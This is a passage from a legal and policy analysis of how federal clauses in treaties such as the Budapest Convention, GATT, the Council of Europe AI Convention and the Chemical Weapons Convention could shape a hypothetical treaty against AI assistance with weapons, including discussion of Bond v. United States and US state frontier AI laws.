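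A divided-duty clause therefore greatly reduces Canada's treaty duties but, on a strict reading, does little to reduce those of countries such as the United States, Australia and India, whose national legislatures can usually implement treaties themselves.

### Clauses that permit a reservation

A divided-duty clause reduces every federation's duties automatically, but under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) a federation must make a reservation to get the reduction. Article 41 lets it reserve the right to take on the duties in Chapter II, which covers criminal offences and investigative powers, in a way that fits its federal principles. The federation must still be able to cooperate with other countries' investigations under Chapter III.

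Article 41 also bars a federation from using the reservation to "exclude or substantially diminish" its Chapter II duties, and requires it to have a broad and effective capacity to enforce the law overall. The United States ratified in 2006 and reserved the right to assume those duties "in a manner consistent with its fundamental principles of federalism".

The explanatory report to that convention describes the gap the negotiators had in mind. US federal criminal law generally covers only conduct that affects interstate or foreign commerce. An attack on a single computer, or on a network inside one building, might be a crime only under state law, and the state might not have a suitable law. If the attacker came in over the internet, federal law would apply. The reservation therefore seems to cover a small set of local cases, which probably wouldn't include a major cyberattack.

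### Clauses that require reasonable measures

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is vaguer. Article XXIV:12 requires a party to take "such reasonable measures as may be available to it" to make regional and local governments comply.

Several disputes about alcohol concerned the meaning of the GATT's federal clause. In 1992 a GATT panel considered a Canadian complaint about beer and wine rules in some US states. It held that the clause was meant for measures that a central government cannot control under its constitution. Because the GATT was part of US federal law and overrode inconsistent state law, the United States could not rely on the clause.

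Canada had a better claim to the clause but no more success in using it. In another 1992 case, a panel considered whether the Canadian government had made serious, persistent and convincing efforts to bring provincial liquor boards into line. It found that Canada had not made such efforts on several practices that a previous panel had condemned. In a separate earlier case, about an Ontario tax exemption for Canadian gold coins, the panel had suggested weighing the harm to trade against the domestic difficulty of securing compliance, but the GATT's members never adopted its report.

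When governments set up the World Trade Organization in 1994, they settled most of the remaining dispute by agreeing that each member is "fully responsible" for its regional and local governments' observance of the rules. If a central government's reasonable measures fail to secure that observance, its trading partners can still seek compensation or suspend trade concessions. In effect, the reasonable-measures test now governs only what the central government must do about a breach.

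A weapons treaty could easily copy the test, but the remedy would be harder to copy. A country can raise tariffs on Canadian whisky to offset lost beer sales, but there is no obvious equivalent if an unsupervised AI model has helped someone build a weapon.

### Articles 33 and 34 of the AI Convention

The most relevant recent federal clause is in the AI Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. Under Article 33(1), a federation may reserve the right to assume its obligations "consistent with its fundamental principles" on relations between the central government and the constituent units, provided that the convention "shall apply to the central government". Under Article 33(2), the central government must inform the units of any provisions within their jurisdiction, "with its favourable opinion", and encourage them to act.

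Under Article 34, a federation must make this reservation in writing when it signs or ratifies. The article allows no other reservation, so a centralised country such as Japan can't make one. Article 32 lets a country limit the territory that the convention covers, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes leaving out part of a territory without a valid reason as incompatible with the treaty's purpose. One of its examples of a valid reason is a different legal system on the matters concerned. A federation might try to stretch that example to cover a province.

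According to paragraph 162 of the report, the drafters included Article 33 so that as many countries as possible could join, because in some federations the central government "may not be constitutionally competent" to fulfil the treaty. They cited as precedents the refugee, arbitration, world heritage and cybercrime conventions and the 1954 convention on stateless persons. Under paragraph 163, any variation in coverage must rest on the constitution or on other fundamental principles and practices about the division of powers. Some articles call for measures that a federation may be unable to make its units adopt (paragraph 164), and paragraph 165 repeats the duty to send the units the provisions with an endorsement.

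Article 33 closely follows the wording of the Budapest Convention but omits the paragraph that stops a federation from substantially diminishing its duties. There is also no duty like the Refugee Convention's to supply a statement of the units' law when another party asks. Parties must send periodic reports, and the Conference of the Parties, which follows the treaty's implementation, may examine the effects of reservations, but its recommendations are not binding.

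The reservation could greatly affect how the convention applies to its main subject, public authorities' use of AI. The Council of Europe counts regional, provincial and municipal bodies as public authorities. Without a reservation, the United States would be responsible for the software that a county uses to assess benefit claims. A reservation might limit that responsibility to federal agencies, and would require the federal government to send the county's state a letter in favour of the convention's provisions.

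The federal clause is ambiguous about whether a subject falls under the jurisdiction of the constituent units when the national government could also regulate it. How much the clause removes from duties about private developers depends on the answer, because California regulates frontier developers today and Congress probably could too. Paragraph 162 suggests a narrow reading of the clause, since it concerns governments that lack the constitutional power to act. Paragraph 163 gives more support to a broad reading. It refers to "well-established domestic law and practice", and a US government might describe the long habit of leaving consumer protection and tort law to the states in those terms.

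The narrow reading is more persuasive, though nobody has tested either one. If unused federal power were enough to trigger the reservation, a federation could reduce its duties by declining to legislate, and the condition that the convention applies to the central government would mean little.

A second uncertainty is whether the duty to commend the treaty applies only to federations that have made the reservation. Article 33(2) does not expressly limit the duty to them. Read literally, it would require a federation that reserved nothing to encourage its units to act, and the federation would remain fully responsible if they didn't. That would be a sensible combination, and a careful central government would probably act this way anyway.

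### Who has joined, and on what terms

The AI Convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe also lists the EU as the only party, and there seem to have been no more ratifications by early December. Even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December, the convention would not take effect until April 2027.

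Four of the signatories are federations: the United States, Canada, Switzerland, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. None has made a federal reservation, but each can still do so when it ratifies, so the lack of reservations is weak evidence of what they will do. The register lists declarations only from the EU, Norway and Ukraine, and those concern private companies and territory. Argentina, Australia and Mexico, which are also federations, took part in the negotiations but have not signed.

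Switzerland has probably done the most public preparation of the four. In February 2025, its government announced in the Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) that it intended to ratify the treaty and amend Swiss law. According to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*, a draft law is due for consultation by the end of 2026, and parliament must give its approval before ratification. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that the federal government was still preparing binding measures as of 28 October.

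The Swiss case also suggests that a federation may not need a federal clause. *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a legal study by the Swiss Federal Office of Justice, starts from the Swiss constitution's requirement that both the federation and the cantons respect international law. If Switzerland ratified the treaty, officials would check the division of powers for each obligation, and the federation, the cantons or both would have to implement it. For data protection, federal law covers companies and federal bodies, while cantonal law covers most processing by cantonal and local bodies. Education is mainly a cantonal responsibility.

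Article 33(2) concerns units that the constitution does not oblige to legislate. If the Swiss constitution obliges the cantons to carry out their share, Switzerland probably could not meet its duty by writing to them. The study's section on the final clauses does not discuss Article 33.

The study also shows how easily evidence of compliance can omit subnational governments. Its 184 pages include the finding that no existing Swiss supervisory authority covers the whole scope of the convention. But the Bundesamt für Justiz reviewed only international and federal law, not cantonal or local law. A treaty body that received only this study would learn a good deal about the federal government's obligations but almost nothing about whether cantons such as Zurich or Geneva had met theirs.

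### Why it is a poor model for a weapons ban

Article 33 is a useful precedent for drafting a federal clause, but it belongs to a treaty with a very different purpose. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention. The drafters took that exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute rather than creating it specifically for AI. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, although those activities must still comply with international law.

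Despite these exclusions, the convention covers some activities connected with weapons. It applies to ordinary police work, including work on threats to public security, as long as national security interests are not at stake. It also applies to dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military or security uses, when people use them for purposes that are not excluded. If a police force used AI to investigate someone suspected of making a toxin, the convention might protect the suspect from misuse of the software, but it would not require the country to punish whoever had supplied AI to help make the toxin.

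The convention also generally does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A supervisor trying to keep AI from helping with weapons would want to see a dangerous model at that stage, before the developer releases it or someone steals it.

The duties concerning private companies are also loose. Each party must address the risks from companies' AI activities, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which the Council of Europe says may include voluntary ones. The convention also does not ban any particular use of AI. The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025) explains that Article 16(4) obliges parties to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium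 on uses they themselves consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A federal reservation removes little from duties this flexible, because a party already has wide discretion over how to comply. The same reservation would remove much more from a treaty that required a criminal ban and compulsory supervision.

### What a party to the illustrative treaty would owe

Suppose Canada has joined the illustrative treaty. Its parliament has made it a crime to supply AI help for weapons, and the courts have ruled that supervising developers is a provincial matter. Eight provinces have passed adequate laws. Two have refused, and a frontier developer has its offices and staff in one of them.

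| Federal clause in the treaty | Has Canada breached the duty to supervise? | Evidence Canada would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-territory clause, as in the covenant on civil and political rights | Yes | The laws of all ten provinces and the territories, with the two gaps identified |
| Divided-duty clause, as in the Refugee Convention | No, if it recommended the rules to both provinces | The constitutional basis for provincial jurisdiction, the recommendations, and a statement of provincial law if another party asks |
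| Reservation with a minimum standard, as in the Budapest Convention | Probably, because a frontier developer has no supervisor | The reservation, its constitutional basis, and figures on which developers the remaining laws cover |
| Reservation without one, as in the AI Convention | Probably not | The reservation, its constitutional basis, proof that the central government complies, and its letters to the provinces |
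| Reasonable-measures clause, as in the original GATT | It depends on how hard Canada tried | Records of negotiations, offers of money, legal action and any federal alternatives it considered |

The same unsupervised developer puts Canada in breach under some of these clauses but not others. A treaty body that reported only whether each party was "in compliance" would hide this. To show it, the body would need to record separately what each party owed and which developers had no supervisor.

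Canada's duty to prohibit would be the same under almost every version of the clause, because criminal law is a federal subject there. The duty to report would mostly remain too, since the central government sends the reports. But under a divided-duty clause, those reports could be accurate yet cover only the federal criminal statute and the central government's letters to the provinces, unless the treaty also required a statement of provincial law.

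A central government can easily document that it recommended rules to a state or province, but even a strongly supportive letter shows only that the governor or premier received it. A treaty body could ask for the date, recipients and text, and check that the central government supported the rules instead of just forwarding them. The State Department sent the *LaGrand* order to Arizona without comment, which would not meet a requirement to give a favourable opinion.

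The result should be different for the United States. Congress could probably legislate, so a divided-duty clause would leave the country with the full duty, even for a developer that California's SB 53 did not cover. The GATT panel's reasoning about beer supports the same conclusion. A US government that wanted a narrower duty would do better with a reservation that referred broadly to "principles of federalism" and left other countries to contest its meaning.

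### Whether the extra members are worth it

The argument for federal clauses is that it is better for Canada to join a treaty that does not fully cover Ontario than to stay out. Canada would still be bound by most of its promises, including those on criminal law, export controls and cooperation with foreign investigators. The clause may also help governments make more honest promises, because a government that knows it cannot command its provinces can say so before it joins rather than accept a duty it expects to breach.

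This argument is strongest for a treaty that regulates a technology concentrated in a few countries. Even if the United States would join a ban on AI help with weapons only with a federal reservation, the ban would be worth far more with the United States than without it.

It is not clear that federations need federal clauses to join treaties. More than 170 countries are parties to the covenant on civil and political rights, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and India, even though Article 50 extends it to all parts of federal states without exception. The Budapest Convention offers a federal reservation, but Germany and Australia joined without using it. ILO conventions have had special terms for federations since 1919, yet the United States has ratified fewer than twenty of roughly 190. This evidence is not decisive, because governments may accept strict wording in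 a human rights treaty when they expect little to happen if they break it, and the United States has other reasons to avoid labour conventions. Still, negotiators should ask a federation to show which duty it cannot perform before they give it a general exemption.

The harm an exemption does also depends on the kind of treaty. Many treaties let other parties protect themselves through reciprocity. Under the New York Convention, for example, a country can rely on the treaty against others only to the extent that it is itself bound. Reciprocity makes some sense for arbitration awards but none for weapons. If a Canadian developer goes unsupervised, France gains nothing from being allowed to leave a French one unsupervised too.

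An exempt province could also attract the developers that most want to avoid supervision. A gap in refugee schooling mostly harms people in the province that created it, but a model trained in an exempt province can be available everywhere the same day.

For the illustrative treaty, the best compromise is probably to allow no federal exemption from the duty to prohibit, but to offer a narrow reservation on the duty to supervise. A federation should be able to use the reservation only where its central government lacks the constitutional power to act, and, as in the Budapest Convention, the reservation should not substantially diminish the duty. Any federation that uses it should have to provide the Refugee Convention's statement of law and practice for every constituent unit, without waiting for another country to ask.

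## How arms control treaties have dealt with federations

A federal reservation like the one suggested for the illustrative treaty would be unusual in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Inter-American convention against illegal firearms trafficking (CIFTA) all lack a federal clause. A federation that joins one of them has the same obligations as a centralised country, across its whole territory.

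| Treaty | Federal clause | What it requires at home | Reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None | International safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, for parties without nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | None | Any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons | Not mentioned |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None | Penal law, a national authority, and notice of both to the OPCW | Forbidden for the articles of the treaty |
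| CIFTA (1997) | None | Criminal offences for illegal manufacture and trafficking of firearms | Allowed on specific provisions, if compatible with the treaty's purpose |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | None | A national system for controlling arms transfers | Allowed if compatible with the treaty's purpose |

Arms control negotiators probably saw little need for a clause on federations, because central governments control armies, borders and foreign trade almost everywhere. Belgium is an exception, since its regions have licensed most arms exports since 2003. The "national control system" that the Arms Trade Treaty requires therefore consists largely of regional systems in Belgium. Belgium still joined the treaty, which makes no allowance for its constitution.

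Two of the treaties contain phrases that resemble a federal clause but are not one. CIFTA makes its rules on conspiracy and similar offences subject to each party's "constitutional principles", but that wording mainly helps countries whose criminal law has no general offence of conspiracy. The Chemical Weapons Convention repeats the Biological Weapons Convention's phrase about constitutional processes, which does not excuse a federation from its obligations under either treaty.

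The Chemical Weapons Convention's silence about federations looks deliberate. Its rules for challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory at short notice, take account of constitutional limits on searches and seizures, so the drafters accommodated national constitutions where they wanted to. They also barred reservations to the articles, so parties could not do what the United States later did with the UN convention on organised crime. When it joined that treaty in 2005, it reserved its position on rare offences "of a purely local character" that federal law might not reach.

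If a treaty has no federal clause, a central government has to identify laws that cover every part of the country before it can say that it complies.

### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article VII is the most developed model of what a weapons treaty asks for at home. For a federation, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. Prohibit. The party must forbid people and companies anywhere on its territory to do what the convention forbids governments to do, and must back the ban with penal legislation. An explanatory paper from the OPCW says the penalties may be criminal or administrative. States or provinces could each pass such a law, but one missing statute would leave a gap.
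2. Follow citizens abroad. The penal law must also cover the party's nationals when they act in other countries. This is awkward to do through constituent units, whose criminal law usually applies only to conduct with some connection to their own territory.
3. Set up a national authority. The OPCW and other parties need one office to deal with. A federation can involve its provinces in the work, but it can't name ten provincial offices as the contact point.
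4. Notify. The party must tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

Parties have found it much easier to set up a national authority than to pass the laws. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the 193 parties, all except Somalia, had a national authority by 31 July 2025. On that date, 130 parties had laws covering all the initial measures, up from 107 in 2013.

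Those initial measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants it must declare. Besides the ban, the penalties, their application abroad and the national authority, they include definitions that match the treaty, controls on the most sensitive chemicals with reports on their import and export, and a legal basis for regulations. Countries with a larger chemical industry need additional measures, such as rules that give inspectors access.

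Federations have not done noticeably worse than other countries. The OPCW reports that the laws of the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany, India, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland cover everything on the initial list. Nigeria and Venezuela cover only part of it. Somalia has no law yet, but federalism is probably not the reason.

The list depends on what governments report about themselves. The OPCW sends every party a form each year and generally leaves a party's status unchanged if the party doesn't reply. Kiribati and Niue are counted as complete based on updates from 2010.

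A complete mark can also leave out something important. The US implementing statute lets the President refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with the convention. But access for inspectors counts as an additional measure, so the refusal power doesn't affect the American entry on the initial list.

### Bond v. United States

Congress passed that statute, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, in 1998. It makes it a federal crime to develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, and it applies to Americans abroad, as Article VII requires. The maximum sentence is life in prison, or death if the crime kills someone. The act's definition of a chemical weapon closely follows the treaty's and is very broad, covering any toxic chemical unless the person has it for a peaceful or other permitted purpose.

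The breadth of that definition became a problem in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over about seven months, Bond went to the friend's home at least 24 times and put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend usually saw the chemicals and avoided them, and her only injury was a slight burn on the thumb, which she rinsed with water.

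The friend repeatedly called the local police, who only suggested that she try the post office. Postal inspectors then set up cameras and filmed Bond stealing mail and tampering with the car. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received a six-year sentence.

All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. States are mainly responsible for punishing local crime, and the Court presumes that Congress does not mean to take over that role unless Congress clearly says so. Roberts found no such statement in the 1998 Act. Its definition of a chemical weapon was so broad, he wrote, that on the government's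 reading a parent who considered killing the family goldfish with vinegar would be guilty of possessing one. He thought this breadth, the severe penalties, and the treaty's focus on warfare and terrorism made the definition ambiguous.

He left open the possibility that a small attack could count, and that the chemicals Bond used could qualify in other circumstances. Poisoning a city's water supply with them might well be a chemical weapons offence. The test depends on both the substance and the circumstances, which makes it less predictable than the text Congress wrote.

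Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the majority had invented the ambiguity. The statute defines its own term, the definition plainly covers what Bond did, and the ordinary meaning of "weapon" is therefore beside the point. That forced them to ask whether Congress could pass such a law at all, and each wrote an opinion explaining why it could not:

- Scalia, joined on this point by Thomas, argued that the Constitution gives Congress power to help the President make treaties, but not to carry them out once made. This would overturn *Missouri v. Holland*.
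- Thomas, joined in most of his opinion by Scalia and Alito, argued that the treaty power itself covers only dealings between nations and does not extend to purely domestic matters.
- Alito accepted that controlling real chemical weapons is a proper subject for a treaty. But if the convention obliged the United States to criminalise conduct like Bond's, he thought it went too far, and Congress could not rely on it.

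These opinions matter less for AI than they might seem to, because the government's lawyers had given up the argument that the 1998 Act regulates interstate commerce and had only the treaty to rely on. A statute on frontier AI developers could rest on the commerce power from the start, but it should still say expressly how far it reaches into local crime.

The ruling left Bond's entire attack on her friend to the states. Roberts listed the Pennsylvania offences that probably covered it, including simple assault, reckless endangerment and harassment. Pennsylvania also has an offence of using a weapon of mass destruction, a term that includes chemical agents, but its prosecutors evidently did not think Bond's conduct qualified. They had charged her only with a minor offence over harassing calls and letters.

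### Whether the ruling left a gap in compliance

The argument that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers private acts of revenge begins with its text. The definition of a chemical weapon sets no minimum quantity and makes no exception for private quarrels. It includes any toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or research, and in a suitable amount. Revenge is not a permitted purpose. Article VII requires parties to forbid private people from doing anything the treaty forbids governments to do, and governments may not keep even a small stock of chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) likewise summarises the duty as outlawing the retention of toxic weapons as well as their production and use.

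Ordinary state criminal law only partly meets that duty. Assault usually requires an injury, an attempt or a threat. Suppose a man in Ohio keeps a jar of poison, intending to hurt his neighbour, but has not yet acted. After *Bond*, the federal Act might no longer cover him, and the assault laws might not either. If he took the jar abroad, Ohio's interest would be weaker still.

The opposite answer is that the convention does not cover this kind of crime. Roberts doubted that governments negotiating over war and terrorism were interested in an assault like Bond's. If the treaty does cover it, he called the treaty "agnostic" about whether the federal or the state level enforces it, because of the phrase about constitutional processes. On that view, Pennsylvania's assault law was one of the ways the United States carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the state had not passed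 it for that purpose.

The second answer is better for conduct like Bond's, because one person attacked another with a chemical and a state could have punished the attack under several laws. Federal prosecutors can still prosecute serious plots after *Bond*. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had tried to buy ricin online and rejected his argument that *Bond* protected him, although that case concerned the similar statute on biological weapons.

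For simple possession, there is probably a gap, but a very small one. The OPCW's list still showed the United States as complete in 2025, but this doesn't settle the matter because the entry relies on what the US government reported. An official filling in a form about prohibitions would have no obvious reason to mention a case about a thumb burn in Pennsylvania.

*Bond* is probably the best American authority for the idea that state law can count towards compliance with a weapons treaty, but it also shows how much proof that takes. Roberts wrote that the laws of every state were sufficient to prosecute Bond, though he cited only Pennsylvania's. A treaty body would want to see the other 49 states' laws and, perhaps more urgently, to know why the police in Pennsylvania did nothing after repeated calls.

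### National laws that bind the units

Joining a treaty gives Canada's parliament no new powers, which could have made the convention much harder to implement there than in the United States. Parliament used powers it already had. In 1995 it passed its own Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, a single federal statute that sets out the prohibitions and provides for the national authority. Because the prohibitions are criminal law, which is a federal matter in Canada, no province had to legislate.

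Section 5 of the Canadian act binds the Crown ("Her Majesty"), including both the federal and provincial governments. The act includes this section because Canadian federal statutes do not normally bind governments without an explicit provision. Otherwise, a provincial ministry that ran a laboratory directly might have argued that the ban did not apply to it.

Australia did much the same in 1994. Its federal act binds the states, and companies need a federal permit to work with the most closely controlled chemicals. The US statute covers states by defining "persons" to include them and their subdivisions. This is compatible with the rule against commandeering because the Supreme Court has let Congress apply a general rule to states that engage in the regulated activity themselves, which is different from ordering them to police other people. If a state university trained a frontier model,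 a federal AI law could therefore cover it as it would a private company.

The Canadian approach might even extend to supervising AI developers. In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a challenge to federal controls on toxic substances by Hydro-Québec, a company owned by the province of Quebec. The court upheld the controls as criminal law, by five votes to four, because they prohibited conduct, set penalties and protected the public from harm. A federal law that banned the release of a dangerous AI model without certain safety tests could have a similar form. But the 1997 vote was close, and in 2010 the court struck down much of a federal law on fertility treatment that relied on the same power, so Canada could not promise a treaty body with much confidence that it could supervise developers this way.

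### Resolution 1540 and its matrix of laws

In April 2004 the UN Security Council went further than any of the treaties by adopting Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, whether or not it has joined those treaties. Each member must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also control related materials at home and at the border. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties that countries never negotiated.

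Governments had six months to send a first report on what they had done or planned to do, and nearly all have now sent at least one. A committee of the Council's members oversees the process. Its experts compare the reports with other official information and enter the results in a matrix for each country, with a line for each activity that the resolution covers. On a line about acquiring biological weapons, for example, they would record any statute that forbids it in one column and the penalties or other enforcement in another.

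Subnational laws can appear in this matrix, but they have no separate place because the form is organised by weapon and activity, not by level of government. Federal statutes therefore tend to fill the space where a federation has them. That is adequate for a subject like making nerve agents, which one national law can cover. It works less well for subjects such as Belgian export licences, where a reader who saw only federal law would miss the offices that make the decisions. A blank is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the regions have no law or that nobody asked them.

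The committee describes the matrix as an aid to dialogue and technical assistance, not a measure of compliance. A mark showing that a country has a law does not mean the country has fully met its duty. This caution is sensible because the experts read texts and do not inspect laboratories, but it also means that Resolution 1540 is not a precedent for treating a table of laws as proof of compliance.

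For the illustrative treaty, a matrix would still be a good place to start, with added columns for the government that passed each law and the developers the law binds. A reader could then see at once, for example, that a federation had listed four state statutes and that none of them bound its fifth developer.

### Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Nuclear safeguards come closest to a working example of verification at two levels. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, dates from 1957 and has the same members as the EU. The European Commission runs its safeguards, which check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty introduced checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, the Europeans did not want two sets of inspectors doing the same work, but other countries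 objected to letting Europe inspect itself.

The treaty let countries make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. In 1973 Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed one together. Under that agreement, the checks on a fuel factory in Germany work like this:

1. The operator measures its nuclear material, keeps accounts and reports them to the Commission.
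2. The Commission's inspectors visit the factory and compare the accounts with what is there.
3. The Commission sends the accounting reports on to the IAEA.
4. IAEA inspectors also visit, often alongside the Commission's, and take measurements of their own.
5. The IAEA draws its own conclusion about whether any material is missing.

The IAEA takes account of Euratom's findings and can do less work because of them, but does not have to accept them. In 1992 the two organisations agreed to avoid duplication by sharing more equipment and analysis, but kept the rule that each must reach its own conclusion.

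The Commission can also warn a company, cut off its nuclear material or put it under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration. However, under a later protocol, in force since 2004, the member states themselves tell the IAEA about some research that involves no nuclear material, because Euratom's accounts would not show it.

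A treaty body for AI with limited staff could build on inspections that California had already carried out, much as the IAEA does with Euratom's, provided that it could repeat some of them. However, Euratom is separate from, and above, the countries whose material it checks, so a German government that wanted to hide something would have to deceive two outside organisations. California is part of the United States, and under the rules on attribution its inspectors are US inspectors. Their findings may be honest and competent, but another party to the treaty would have reason to regard them as the United States checking itself.

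The IAEA also has an agreed quantity to measure, which an AI inspectorate would lack at first. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the operator's records. If they find less than the operator declared, they know to ask about the shortfall.

### From chemicals to privately built software

The chemical weapons regime is a better guide to AI than the nuclear one, mainly because it already covers private industry on a large scale. Companies that have nothing to do with weapons declare what they make and admit foreign inspectors, and federations have implemented these requirements through national law. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical plants, so a treaty body would identify them much more easily, although supervising them would raise harder technical questions.

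The convention also forbids anyone to assist "in any way" with a chemical weapon, and Article VII requires parties to apply the ban to private people. The 1998 US Act contains a matching offence, so someone who knowingly used an AI model to help a terrorist make a nerve agent would already be committing a federal crime. The United States could cite the Act as partial evidence that it meets the illustrative treaty's duty to prohibit, without waiting for any state to legislate. The Act would do little about a company whose model gave the same help to a stranger without the company's knowledge, because that calls for supervision, which the Act does not cover.

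The campaigners Kiyaei and Roul (2025), in *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called on the OPCW's members to address AI-driven threats under the existing convention. This would avoid negotiating a new treaty, but it could cover only chemical weapons. The convention's industry rules apply to chemicals and the plants that handle them, so they would not cover an AI developer, which has neither.

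The precedents fit AI worst on location. A chemical plant is in one state or province, and a shipment has to cross a border to leave it. A company can train a model in one state, run it on computers in a second and sell access in all fifty. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy, and inspecting the company later will not show where the copies went. A law in the developer's home state can therefore do a great deal before release but very little afterwards. Supervision by the home state would be a reasonable approximation of national control for a chemical plant, but not for published software.

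Software also changes faster than chemistry, and national laws have been slow to reflect changes even to the chemical rules. In November 2019 the convention's parties added new nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change applied in the domestic law of only 82 of the 193 parties. Another 12 were working on it, and the rest had either not acted or not reported whether they had. Part of the difference comes from drafting, because a national law that refers directly to the treaty's list can change when the list does, while one that copies out the list has to be amended.

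An AI treaty would probably have to revise its technical thresholds more often than once in two decades. If a federation relied on state laws that each included the threshold in their own text, every state legislature would have to vote on each revision, and the country could fall out of compliance even if no state repealed its law.

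## What US state frontier AI laws can show about the United States

Three states have frontier AI laws that the United States might cite to a treaty body. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). AEI's report *Regulating the Frontier* listed only those three in October 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but a treaty body can't count bills as evidence of compliance.

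### What the laws require

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model above the computing threshold and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Smaller companies that train frontier models have some of these duties, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers.

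New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed before it took effect. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate publishes, repealed the original article and replaced it with one much closer to California's law, so a treaty body that had filed the first version would already have an outdated text.

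| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Required link to the state | None stated | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
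| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents | Due 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

The Illinois law goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits could become the best evidence from any of the three states, because someone other than the developer would check its compliance. But the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start only in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

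Here is how the California and New York laws measure up against the illustrative treaty.

| Treaty duty | Does the content match? | Does it cover everyone? | Does anyone enforce it? | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | No. Neither law makes AI help with weapons or cyberattacks a crime. | No. Both bind developers, not people who misuse a model. | There is no ban to enforce. | There is no ban to preserve. |
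| Supervise | Partly. Both require disclosure, but neither lets an official order changes to a model. | Probably most leading developers, with gaps for models used only inside a company elsewhere | California has sued one developer, at least partly under older, general law. New York cannot start until 2027. | Either legislature can repeal its law, and federal law could displace both. |
| Report | Partly. State officials may send incident reports to Washington but don't have to. | Only a narrow class of incidents | Each state must publish yearly totals, starting in 2027 and 2028. | It depends on state officials continuing to cooperate. |

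### Why disclosure is not a ban

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it will release a model even if tests show a substantial chance that it could help someone make a toxin. If the company publishes the framework, follows it and describes the tests honestly, it has probably complied with SB 53. Customers and journalists might punish the company, but the statute sets no limit on the risk it may take. California's legislature chose this approach deliberately. A California State Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. Brookings likewise says that California chose transparency over control or restrictions on capabilities.

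The statute also describes a narrower set of dangers than the treaty does. An AI cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helped a gang plan an attack on a power grid would seem to fall outside that part of the definition, though the treaty would ban such help. The definition also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. The second exclusion makes sense for a state, which can't regulate federal agencies, but a weapons treaty is supposed to bind governments primarily.

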